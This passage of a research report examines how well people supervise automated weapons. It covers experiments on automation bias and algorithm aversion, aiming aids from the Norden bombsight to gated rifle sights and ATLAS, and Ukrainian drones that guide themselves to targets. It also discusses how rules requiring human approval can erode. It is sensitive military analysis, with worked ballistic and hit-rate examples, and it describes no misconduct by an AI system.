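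*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a more recent experiment, in which 135 people played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which it had carried. A human-like robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, so its advice was worthless. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

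Participants' first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent.

However, they seem to have been more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. If their first answers were as accurate in these trials as in the rest, they would have given up about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. People who kept their first answer had also been more confident in it (66 per cent on average) than people who changed (49 per cent).

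It is also debatable whether participants were wrong to change their answers. The robot had told them that it was fallible but programmed to process images, and they never learned whether they or the robot had been right. Someone who thinks a partner is as accurate as they are has no reason to prefer their own answer when the two disagree. The experiment shows how much damage bad advice can do when people can't check it, whereas people in Skitka's experiment could check the machine but didn't.

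### People who only monitor lose the picture and the skill

A supervisor who notices a fault must still work out what is happening and what to do. Endsley and Kiris studied this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with different amounts of help from a computer, which then failed. People who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide by themselves. These effects were smaller when people had kept some part in the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the change from actively working through information to passively receiving it.

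One argument for requiring an operator's consent to each attack is that it gives the operator a reason to follow events. But this helps only if the operator thinks about each decision. An operator who presses "approve" every time the button lights up is formally in the loop but may understand no more than someone watching an automatic system.

Skill fades over months and years. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation flew tended to do worse at these tasks.

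Pressing the right buttons is a weapon crew's equivalent of flying by hand, and judging whether a track is really a missile is its equivalent of a pilot's mental work. If crews, like pilots, lose the mental skills first, drills that test only button-pressing will not reveal the loss. Hawley made the same complaint about Patriot training.

### Does experience of AI change how much people trust it?

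*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on a military task. The participants were about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They looked at each picture of an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and judged from features such as the shape of the wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After most answers, they received a suggestion from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

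The researchers also scored each person's background in AI by combining their knowledge of it, familiarity with it and experience of using or programming it. They expected people with no background to distrust AI, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with a lot to judge it about right.

With other differences allowed for, people with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after advice from an AI. This rose to 25 per cent for people with middling scores and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest. The curve was steepest for familiarity alone, where the figures were 19, 29 and 22 per cent. People were also more likely to accept advice from a well-tested adviser, and less likely to accept any advice if they had done well in the practice rounds.

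These are differences in how often people changed their answers, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a higher figure isn't necessarily worse. Participants were right in only 53 per cent of the practice rounds, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly. Horowitz and Kahn did find that among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background used the AI's advice more accurately, with the share of correct changes rising from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

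*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets did the same task in 2025. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's features for themselves, cadets changed their answer to match wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the survey group. These percentages are of all trials, including the roughly half in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the survey group 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

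Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 per cent of the time) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 per cent). The description made almost no difference to the public group.

The comparison can't show that military training explains the cadets' advantage. Cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77 per cent right in practice against 52 per cent. Their advantage remained after the analysis adjusted for this, but the groups also differed in nationality, and the cadets took the test three years later, after AI chatbots had become common. A person's AI background did not predict their errors once the analysis allowed for which group they were in, which counts against the idea that lessons about AI explain the advantage.

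Other cadets were easier to influence when the question had no checkable answer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced a fictional war in which they had to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians'. The adviser first recommended the choice with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again.

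The robot changed the minds of 20 of 41 cadets and the human 10 of 21, almost the same proportion. That suggests the cadets were responding to advice in general rather than to a machine's authority. Some may have changed their minds only because they took the repeated question as a hint to reconsider. Every cadet received advice, so the study could not show how many would have changed their minds without it.

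### When people trust a machine too little

A supervisor can also stop a correct attack or ignore a real warning. "Algorithm aversion" is the tendency to reject a computer's advice even when it is more reliable than human judgment. The West Point experiment shows that this tendency is hard to measure.

Kahn and colleagues reported that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and concluded that aversion was far more common than automation bias. They describe counting only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their totals appear to include trials in which it agreed. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44 per cent of them, which gives about 519 trials with AI advice of any kind. The article counts 516. If so, a cadet who was right, heard the AI confirm it and kept the answer would count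 as rejecting correct advice. The true rate of aversion is probably much lower.

The same article gives USS Vincennes as an example of aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified the airliner as civilian but the crew rejected this. The ship's tapes don't support that account, because Aegis recorded the airliner's climb correctly but did not identify it as an airliner.

Ignoring a machine can also be good judgement. Suppose an alarm detects every missile but also goes off for one friendly aircraft in 100. If 1,000 friendly aircraft pass for every missile, 10 of every 11 alarms are false. An operator is then usually right to doubt an alarm, but may also doubt the real one.

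Air traffic controllers seem to respond well to automated warnings, even when many are false. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), by Wickens and colleagues, examined 495 collision warnings and found that 45 per cent were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings ignored more of them, but there was no sign that they ignored real ones or reacted more slowly. They often spotted the conflict and redirected an aircraft before the warning sounded. The study is more convincing than most laboratory findings because the controllers were doing their ordinary work. They also had their own view of the traffic and usually had minutes to act.

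People can also improve on a machine's work. In one simulation of a network of unmanned vehicles, people who guided the automated planner raised the system's performance by up to 50 per cent, but they added little to tasks that needed fast, precise calculation. Human supervision is most useful when the person has information the machine doesn't, such as a pilot's radio call or a change in the flight schedule.

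### What reduces the errors

Mackworth found two remedies for inattention that still look practical. Performance held up when people alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests, or when the experimenter told them after each signal whether they had caught it. A ship can rotate its operators, but feedback is harder to provide when real attacks are rare. Crews would need practice targets mixed into ordinary watches, and safeguards against firing at a real aircraft by mistake.

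Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability in a follow-up experiment in 2000. Students made fewer errors of both kinds when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they expected to justify their response speed. A crew that knows its commanders will judge it mainly on fast reactions may therefore check less, even if nobody intends this.

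In another experiment by the same group, training that warned people about automation bias had a more limited effect, reducing errors of commission but not of omission. It is easier to question a recommendation on the screen than to remember to look for something the screen doesn't show. Pairs made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, which casts doubt on the common idea that two operators make a weapon safer, at least if both look at the same display.

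Changing what the display shows may work better. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), whose work Cummings and Guerlain discuss, tested advice for pilots whose aircraft were icing up. Pilots with accurate advice did better than pilots with none, but pilots with wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should show the state of the aircraft and not tell the pilot what to do. An air-defence display could likewise show that a track is climbing and has answered a civilian radio challenge, and let the operator classify it. However, reading the evidence takes longer than reading a classification, and an operator facing a missile at close range may not have time.

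*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concluded from an aviation case that an interface can mislead even highly trained pilots. It recommended that designers keep to a consistent approach and tell people who learned the old version when an upgrade departs from it.

A more accurate machine makes fewer errors, but people can become less able to catch them. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The more accurate machine can still be safer overall. If errors fall from 50 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, and the share that supervisors catch falls from half to a fifth, four errors get through instead of 25.

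### Does requiring approval protect better than allowing a veto?

The invented air-defence gun from the start of the report helps separate these causes. Its computer labelled 50 of every 1,000 friendly aircraft as hostile. The first row of the table repeats the earlier result, and the other rows show what happens if the operator trusts the machine too much or pays too little attention.

| Operator | Fails to respond | Accepts a false label | Friendly aircraft shot at, in the loop | Friendly aircraft shot at, on the loop |
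|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 20% | 10% | 4 | 14 |
| Trusts the machine too much | 20% | 50% | 20 | 30 |
| Pays too little attention | 60% | 10% | 2 | 32 |

When the operator trusts the machine too much, the gun shoots at 16 more friendly aircraft in both settings. Requiring approval still saves 10 aircraft, but 20 are lost despite it. When the operator stops paying attention, requiring approval saves 30 aircraft, but the gun also fails to fire at 570 of the 950 missiles the computer recognised, because nobody answered the requests for approval.

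Requiring approval therefore protects friendly aircraft well when the operator doesn't respond, but poorly when the operator wrongly believes an aircraft is hostile. The setting probably changes how operators behave, contrary to the table's assumption, but the experiments don't establish in which direction. Having to approve attacks may keep operators more involved, as Endsley and Kiris's results suggest, but approving hundreds of correct recommendations may teach them to stop checking.

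The use of students limits how far these findings apply to combat. Students train for an hour or two, nobody dies if they are wrong, and they have little reason to doubt the equipment an experimenter hands them. The West Point results suggest student experiments may overstate how often soldiers follow bad advice. But laboratory machines fail far more often than real ones. Skitka's computer missed or misreported about one event in ten, and Holbrook's robot was useless. A Patriot operator might see thousands of correct classifications before a wrong one, which should make the wrong one harder to catch. Fear, noise and lack of sleep could make it harder still, though real danger might make people more alert.

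None of these experiments put trained air-defence crews through the same attacks in both settings, with realistically rare faults. Until one does, there is a reasonable case for requiring approval when the crew has minutes and can check the machine against an independent source, such as another unit's radar or a flight schedule. If an operator who must approve the shot has only a few seconds and the machine's own display, they will probably either approve it without checking or run out of time to fire.

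## What do automatic aiming aids take over from the shooter?

Most automatic aiming aids calculate where to aim and determine when to fire, but leave a person to choose the target. Sights that point out people or vehicles to attack begin to take over that choice. A drone takes it over completely when it loses contact with its operator and looks for a target by itself.

A soldier who shoots at a passing drone with an ordinary rifle controls five things. The soldier chooses the target and an aim point ahead of the drone, where the bullet should meet it. The soldier also controls where the rifle points, which is never exactly the aim point because hands shake, and when the trigger moves. Until then, the soldier can still decide not to fire, perhaps because someone shouts that the drone is friendly. An aid can take over one of these five things without affecting the others, even though together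 they take only a second or two and feel like one act. The gun directors of the 1920s took over the aim point and left the rest to the crew.

### The Norden bombsight

A bomb keeps moving forward as it falls. If an aircraft flies at 100 metres per second at a height of 6,000 metres, its bomb falls for about 35 seconds and lands about 3,500 metres ahead of the release point, ignoring air resistance. The crew must therefore release the bomb long before the aircraft is over the target. The bomb lands about 105 metres off if they misjudge the aircraft's speed over the ground by 3 metres per second, and 50 metres too far forward if they release it half a second late.

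American bombers in the Second World War carried the Norden bombsight, which Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes as a mechanical aid for calculating the point at which to release the bombs. The bombardier set the height, the airspeed and figures for the type of bomb. He then found the target through a telescope that gyroscopes kept steady, and turned knobs until the crosshairs stayed on it. The rate at which the telescope had to tilt gave the aircraft's speed over the ground, and any sideways slip gave the effect of the wind.

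The sight sent course corrections to the autopilot, so the bombardier steered the aircraft by turning the knobs. When the telescope reached the calculated angle, about 30 degrees from the vertical in this example, the sight released the bombs.

The Norden therefore handled three of the five choices in the 1940s. It calculated the release point, steered the aircraft there and set the moment of release. But it could not tell a factory from a hospital. Commanders chose the target before take-off, and the bombardier had to recognise it. He could stop the attack until the bombs dropped, but nobody could intervene in the 35 seconds after that.

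Bombing remained imprecise even after the bombsight took over three choices from the bombardier. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found that only about a fifth of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. The sight could not correct for cloud hiding the target or a pilot dodging anti-aircraft fire.

### Holding down the button

Jets made it harder to time a bomb's release. A bomb dropped from a jet flying level at 250 metres per second and a height of 3,000 metres falls for about 25 seconds and travels about 6,200 metres forward. Releasing it a tenth of a second early or late shifts where it lands by 25 metres. Since the 1960s, bombing computers have given pilots two ways to handle this problem.

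In one type of aiming aid, a computer continuously calculates where a bomb would land if the pilot released it now and marks that point on the display. The pilot flies the mark onto the target and still chooses when to press the release button.

In the other, the pilot marks the target, then holds down the release button to give consent and follows a steering line. The computer drops the bomb when the aircraft reaches the right point, but only if the pilot is still holding the button. A pilot who presses it 10 seconds before the release therefore has almost 10 seconds to reconsider and let go. The drawback is that the pilot consents before the release and has to notice anything that changes in the meantime.

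In both methods the pilot is in the loop, but nobody can recall an ordinary bomb once it drops. Some guided bombs changed this. Kahn traces a line from the Norden to the laser-guided bombs of the Vietnam War, which follow a laser spot that an operator holds on the target. The operator can move the spot onto empty ground while the bomb is falling, and so has much of the 25 seconds to call off the attack. The satellite-guidance kits of the late 1990s needed only coordinates. A bomb with such a kit flies to them even if someone typed them wrongly or a bus has stopped there since the release. Satellite-guided bombs are more convenient and work through cloud, but they give the crew less time to call off the attack.

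Some jobs are safer when the person leaves the controls alone. For example, Kahn notes that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots not to touch the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer holds the correct angle better than they can. The flight manual advises them to stay "out of the loop", which here means the feedback loop that controls the aircraft, not the decision to attack.

### Rifles that wait until the aim is right

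In a rifle with gated firing, the shooter holds the trigger and a computer releases the shot only when it predicts a hit.

In Scientific American's *Now you're a sharpshooter*, a reporter describes firing such a rifle, made by the American company TrackingPoint. He lined up a white dot with the target and pressed a red button beside the trigger, which left an electronic tag on the target. He then held down the trigger while he moved the crosshairs towards the tag, and the rifle fired when they met. A specialist from the company, who had shot competitively all his life, claimed he could teach a beginner in half an hour to shoot as well as he did.

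SMASH, from the Israeli company Smart Shooter, does much the same for moving targets. Wasserbly (2023) explains that it finds a target in the sight's view and draws a box around it. The shooter selects and locks onto the target with a switch on the front of the rifle. The rifle then fires only when the sight is positioned to hit, allowing for the target's movement. A pistol grip blocks the shot until then, according to *This 'Guaranteed Hit' Tech Could Be Added to Army’s Next-Gen Squad Weapon* (2020).

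Suppose a drone crosses from left to right at 10 metres per second, 200 metres away, and the bullet averages 800 metres per second. The bullet takes a quarter of a second to get there. The drone moves 2.5 metres in that time, so the rifle must point that far ahead of it, an angle of about 0.7 degrees. The bullet also drops about 30 centimetres on the way, so the rifle must point that much higher.

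The computer can't measure the drone's speed directly from the picture. The drone crosses the view at about 2.9 degrees per second, and the computer needs its distance to calculate how far ahead to aim. If the computer used a distance of 100 metres, it would calculate half the bullet's actual flight time and aim ahead by only half the angle needed. The bullet would pass 1.25 metres behind the drone.

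A shooter who knows the correct lead can still miss because their hands are moving. Suppose the drone is 30 centimetres wide and the rifle's line of fire sweeps past the correct point at 3 metres per second, measured at the drone's distance. The line stays close enough for a hit for only a tenth of a second. A shooter who waits to see the alignment before pulling the trigger needs about two-tenths of a second to react, and by then the line is 60 centimetres past the point. A computer that checks the alignment many times a second can fire within that tenth of a second.

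But the sight can't correct the bullet's path after the shot. If the drone brakes as the rifle fires, slowing by 10 metres per second every second, it will be about 31 centimetres short of the predicted place when the bullet arrives, and the bullet will miss. Futurism's *Point And Shoot* nevertheless quotes a Smart Shooter employee as saying that SMASH lets a weapon fire only when it's "a guaranteed hit". This is the maker's claim, and independent hit rates are hard to find.

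Armies have bought SMASH anyway. Smart Shooter told Janes that the Pentagon's office for countering small drones picked it in June 2020 as the only weapon of its kind for soldiers on foot. The US Army ordered more in October 2023, according to Wasserbly. We Are The Mighty, a military website openly enthusiastic about the product, reports that US soldiers and Marines now have it on their rifles. However, the Army chose a Vortex Optics sight for its new infantry rifle in 2022. That sight measures the distance and shows the corrected aim point, but the soldier alone controls when the rifle fires.

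With SMASH, the person chooses the target and points the rifle, and the computer chooses the aim point and the moment to fire. The shooter can cancel the shot by letting go of the trigger. The time available to cancel depends on the shooter's aim, because the rifle may fire immediately or only after several seconds of wobbling. If the shooter has not noticed a reason to cancel by the last two-tenths of a second, it is too late to react.

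This matters most when the target is a criminal hiding behind a hostage, a use that Smart Shooter itself advertises. The shooter commits by pulling the trigger, and the computer makes what the company calls the "split-second decision" on when to fire. A hostage walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 30 centimetres while the shooter is still reacting. A sight that predicts only whether the bullet will reach the locked target would not stop the shot if someone stepped into the bullet's path.

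The gate also lets the computer block a shot the shooter wants, which no earlier rifle could do, though the computer can't fire one the shooter hasn't asked for. When the target is a drone overhead, waiting for a good shot saves ammunition and reduces stray bullets. But a soldier who meets an enemy at a street corner may need to fire at once, even with poor aim.

In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems* (2019), Cooke, an engineer at West Point, writes that software can already stop a weapon from firing at anything it doesn't classify as an enemy. He asks how often such a weapon may block a soldier's shot and still count as safe. The software in this kind of weapon has to classify the target as well as check the aim.

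### Sights that propose targets

The aids described so far need a person to find the target first. In early 2019, the US Army presented to industry a programme called the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS), whose software was to search an armoured vehicle's camera images for targets and aim the gun at them. A crew member would then decide whether to fire. The Army wanted crews to find, identify and engage targets at least three times faster than by hand. After press reports compared ATLAS to a killer robot, the Army added a statement that the work was subject to the Pentagon's directive on autonomy.

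A soldier using SMASH finds the target, and the computer picks the moment to fire. ATLAS gives the first task to the computer and the second to the gunner. A rule that a human must pull the trigger would therefore allow ATLAS but might rule out SMASH, even though a soldier using SMASH has more say over who gets shot.

Aids like ATLAS begin to take over the selection of targets. The gunner is still in the loop and makes the final choice, but chooses from what the software has found. Suppose ten people are in a street and two of them are armed. The software marks one of the armed men and a man carrying a pipe. A gunner who looks only at the marked figures may shoot the man with the pipe and will overlook the second armed man. Skitka's students made the same kinds of error, commission and omission, with their gauges. Even if the gunner rejects the man with the pipe, the software has already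 narrowed the choice from ten people to two.

SMASH comes close to this line because it also draws boxes around possible targets. But it searches only the view from a rifle the shooter has already raised, and when the target is a drone, there is usually little else in the sky. In a crowded street, the same box would influence the shooter's choice of target more.

A sight that only marks the people in view leaves the soldier to judge whether they are enemies, while one that labels them as threats takes over that judgment too. Cooke described sights in development at the Army's weapons laboratory that would classify people as threats or nonthreats and show where friendly soldiers were. A network would also assign targets to individual soldiers so that two of them didn't shoot at the same one. He expected all this within 10 to 20 years.

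A research programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, avoided the label for this reason. Holland Michel (2023) describes the programme, URSA, in *Inside the messy ethics of making war with machines*. It used robots and drones to look for ambushes ahead of troops in cities. On the advice of an ethics and law group, the software marked people only as "persons of interest", not as threats. DARPA also dropped a plan for the software to work out people's intentions. The system was first designed as a wrist device for soldiers, but the advisers thought that someone under fire would have no time to question it, so DARPA gave it to a dedicated operator well behind the fighting.

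Holland Michel reports from company materials that Fire Weaver, a system from the Israeli manufacturer Rafael, finds enemy positions, works out which unit is best placed to attack each one, and puts a crosshair on the target in that unit's sights. One of the company's videos shows the person choosing between two buttons, "Approve" and "Abort". The weapon does not fire until the person approves, so the person can take as long as the situation allows. That may not be long, since the enemy may be about to fire and the system is meant to save time.

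### Drones that steer the last stretch by themselves

Terminal guidance lets a drone or missile steer itself over the last stretch to its target. In Ukraine, it solves a problem with small attack drones, which pilots fly by watching video from an onboard camera. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues explain in *Mapping the MilTech War* (2026) that jamming or terrain often cuts the radio link in the last few hundred metres. The pilot then loses control of the drone just when accurate steering matters most.

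Suppose a drone is flying towards a truck at 25 metres per second and loses its link when it is 500 metres away. The drone needs 20 seconds to cover that distance. If the truck is driving at 10 metres per second, it moves 200 metres in that time, so a drone that flew straight on would have little chance of hitting it.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of one such aid. A pilot from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law flew a drone over a field outside Kyiv, selected an old car that a colleague was driving along a dirt road, and waited for a red flash on the screen, which meant the drone had locked on. The pilot then let go of the stick, and the drone followed the car by itself. The Fourth Law's device takes over for the last 500 metres, and dozens of Ukrainian military units already use the drone. The tester in charge told NPR that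 humans select the target.

The simplest systems follow a target without identifying it. Their software stores the pattern of light and dark that the pilot has marked, looks for the closest match in each new picture, and steers to keep that match in the centre. At 30 pictures a second, a truck driving at 10 metres per second moves only about 33 centimetres between pictures, so the software only has to search a small area. Kostiuk and colleagues distinguish these systems from more advanced ones that are trained on examples to recognise types of object. The trained systems are better at staying on the target when smoke, trees or other vehicles make it harder to pick out.

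A drone that has locked onto a car its pilot chose is like a fire-and-forget missile, except that the pilot can still change their mind while the link works. In the example, the pilot could have 20 seconds to do so or no time at all, and the drone is most useful when the pilot has no time.

The drones have spread quickly. Of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine contracted for in 2024, 10,000 had AI features, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of such features to 2025 on short-range drones and 2026 on longer-range ones. Interceptor drones use the same method against Russian attack drones, flying on by themselves once an operator has locked onto the target, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам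 находит и уничтожает цель* (2026).

### How often the drones hit

The best-known figures come from Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes her as saying that drones that navigate by themselves succeed about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for drones under manual control. The article describes the improvement as "three- or four-fold", which is on the low side, since those figures imply a factor of between 3.5 (from 20 to 70 per cent) and eight (from 10 to 80 per cent).

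Both rates depend on whether a unit counts every launch as an attempt, including drones that broke down or never found a target, or only drones that reached a target. Losing the radio link may not explain the whole gap. Army Technology cites a report that drones steered through a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, fail to hit up to 80 per cent of the time. If so, finding a target and flying well are large parts of the problem, and terminal guidance helps only at the end of the flight.

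A 2026 test was smaller but gave a clearer result. According to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones with AI*, drones from seven companies each had to fly 2 kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each company needed two hits in up to three attempts, and six of the seven passed.

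The buyer ran this test, which makes it more credible than a maker's demonstration. But it doesn't show that the drones hit 86 per cent of the time. If every company's drone had a 60 per cent chance of hitting on each attempt, six or more of the seven would still pass in about 23 per cent of such tests. In the scenario the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine describes, the vehicle also had no jammers or decoys. The ministry adds that successful AI-guided strikes increased tenfold from the start of the year, but without a starting number this is little evidence of how often a drone hits.

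Counts of strikes from the front can't fill the gap. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source as saying that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets, American-made attack drones with a range of over 200 kilometres, in three months. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, reports that analysts assessed there were 130 strikes by drones of this class on Russian logistics vehicles in May. Dividing one figure by the other wouldn't give a reliable hit rate, because they cover different months and kinds of target, and analysts can count only the strikes they can see.

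### When the drone finds its own target

The first three aids in the table correct the aim at a target a person chose, while the last corrects it at a target the machine chose. ATLAS is in between.

| Aid | Target | Aim point | Pointing | Moment of release | When a person can still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norden bombsight | Person | Machine | Machine, through the autopilot | Machine | Until the bombs drop |
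| Computed release with a held button | Person | Machine | Person, following a steering line | Machine | Until the bomb drops, by letting go |
| Gated rifle sight | Person | Machine | Person | Machine | Until the shot, by letting go |
| ATLAS | Machine proposes, person accepts | Machine | Machine | Person | Until the person fires |
| Drone with a marked target | Person | Machine | Machine | Machine | While the radio link works |
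| Drone that searches for a target | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | While the radio link works |

How much control a person loses to a machine depends more on which choices it makes than on how many. The Norden made three choices, but they affected only where the bombs fell. ATLAS would have made only two outright and shared a third, yet it would have affected who or what the crew attacked.

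The last two rows look almost the same, and the drones in them may have the same hardware. A speaker at CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* event distinguished the two main functions of AI on small drones, which are steering over the last stretch and recognising targets. One module with a camera and a chip can do both. A software update could therefore turn a drone that follows a marked truck into one that looks for trucks.

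Some products already combine them. CSIS describes a kit from the Ukrainian company ZIR System that detects targets by itself. By the company's account, it locks onto them from 1 kilometre away and can fly without its operator for up to 3 kilometres, which takes two minutes at 25 metres per second. It recognises tanks, artillery, infantry, civilian cars and minivans, but recognising a minivan doesn't establish who is driving it. The company is also working towards a drone that is assigned a zone before take-off and then finds and attacks targets there without any communication.

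A drone can also change its target without anyone intending it to. Suppose a pilot marks one of two similar trucks, the link fails, and both trucks pass under trees for four seconds. When they come out, the software looks for the closest match to what it was following and may pick the other truck. A comparable error occurred when the gun on Yugiri hit the aircraft towing its target. The error hardly matters if both trucks belong to the same enemy convoy, but if the other truck is an ambulance, the drone attacks it even though the pilot chose correctly. Software trained to recognise ambulances might avoid this, so better recognition can help keep a drone on the target a person chose, as well as choose targets in that person's place.

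An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said that an operator can guide a drone to the area where a target is, and if contact then fails, the drone searches for the target and identifies it on its own. He considered fully autonomous weapons premature, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone could go wrong on the way and endanger civilians or friendly troops.

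It is not clear how often Ukrainian drones find targets that an operator has not marked. Rozouvan reports that the Hornet can detect, track and engage targets autonomously, and that most Hornet strikes used AI "guidance and targeting". RSIS says only that drones of this class home in on their targets semi-autonomously. Both descriptions could apply whether the operator marks each truck on a screen or sends the drone to a road and lets it find a truck there.

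The ministry says a human still decides whether to carry out a strike, but this leaves open whether a human also selects the target, because the decision to strike could come at launch. If a person sends the drone to attack any truck on a road, the drone selects the target, as does the missile sent to look for any tank of one model.

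## Does aiming assistance lead to machines choosing targets?

Automatic aiming alone doesn't seem to lead to machines choosing targets. Bombsights have calculated when to release bombs since the 1940s, and people still choose what to bomb. Machines began choosing targets where people had too little time to decide, as on ships under missile attack, or could lose contact with the weapon, as when a drone's signal is jammed. Good results can also make an armed force more willing to let a machine choose. This probably happened with Patriot after 1991, but Patriot was already classifying targets, so it is weak evidence about aiming aids for bombs and rifles.

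### Singer's argument

In the 2000s, Singer found that when he raised the human role in robotic war, specialists and officers either changed the subject or insisted that people would always be in the loop. He thought people had been leaving the loop since the Second World War. He didn't number his premises, but they can be set out like this:

1. Machines took over calculations that people could not do in time.
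2. The machines were reliable, so people came to trust them with more.
3. Large numbers of robots, jamming, fast attacks and the wish to return fire each gave armed forces a reason to let machines fire without waiting for a person.
4. Each exception made the next one easier to accept.
5. Officials went on promising a human "in the loop", while that person's part shrank to a veto that crews were reluctant to use.

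Authority to attack therefore passes to machines one step at a time, while the official promise stays the same.

The claim about calculation is the easiest to support. Singer cites the Norden bombsight and a B-52 navigator from the 1991 Gulf War who wrote that the computer opened the bomb doors and "dropped the weapons into the dark".

Singer quotes John Tirpak, the editor of Air Force Magazine, who expected people to trust robots that had a record of finding the right targets. But a bombsight that has released a thousand bombs on time has no such record. Its success is a good reason to trust the next release, but doesn't show that it could choose a target. People might extend their trust from one task to the other anyway, but Singer gives no evidence that they do.

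He gives the example of a US Army plan for two soldiers to supervise ten ground robots, each of which would need permission to fire. Suppose each robot sends one request a minute. If a soldier needs 10 seconds to judge a request, the two can answer 12 a minute and keep up. If a soldier needs 20 seconds, they can answer only six, and four robots are left waiting. The Army could add soldiers or use fewer robots, but it wanted robots partly to save on personnel, so it would be tempted to let them fire without permission.

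Jamming creates another exception. If a robot can fire only with permission, an enemy can disarm it by cutting its communications link. Officers told Singer that they disliked taking people out of the loop but needed a backup plan for a robot that was "fighting blind". The need to react quickly had already led to an exception in C-RAM, which Singer describes as shooting down rockets and mortar shells without a human command.

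Return fire was the most tempting exception to human control. Some robots could already find a sniper and point a laser at him, and a US officer remarked that such a machine could also shoot him. Noah Shachtman, a journalist who covered the military, thought people objected less to a machine shooting back than to one shooting first.

Narrow exceptions can add up. In an invented example, drones must ask permission to attack unless jamming cuts the link, there is no time to ask, or the drone is returning fire. Jamming cuts the link in 30 of every 100 attacks. There is no time to ask in a fifth of the other 70, which adds 14, and the drone is returning fire in a tenth of the remaining 56, which adds about six. About half of all attacks then need no permission, although no single exception covers a third of them. This can happen without anyone trusting the machines more, so the exceptions could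 erode the rule even if Singer is wrong about trust.

### Adams's forecast

Singer relied partly on Thomas Adams, a retired US Army colonel who expected people to lose control of war altogether. In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, Adams (2001) borrowed the term "human space" for a battlefield that people can perceive with their own senses. He thought war had begun to leave this space when crews started firing at marks on a radar screen. He expected future weapons to be "too fast, too small, too numerous" for people to direct, and he doubted that armed forces could avoid this.

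Aviation Week covered his forecast that December. According to a copy of the article that I. M. Esperto posted on a pilots' forum, the difference between machines that assist with attack decisions and machines that make them "is a matter of programming". If so, the last step from aiding a person to replacing one would take little work.

Similar forecasts have continued. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, published by the US Marine Corps University, describes a future "hyperwar" in which people may make almost no decisions. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, replied that analysts had already predicted in the 1960s that human performance would matter much less in combat.

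Adams was right about speed in missile defence, where a person may have only a few seconds to respond. Large numbers have had less effect than he expected. Ukraine contracted for a huge number of drones in 2024, but only about one in 200 had AI features. These features spread in 2025 and 2026, but they were mainly used to counter jamming.

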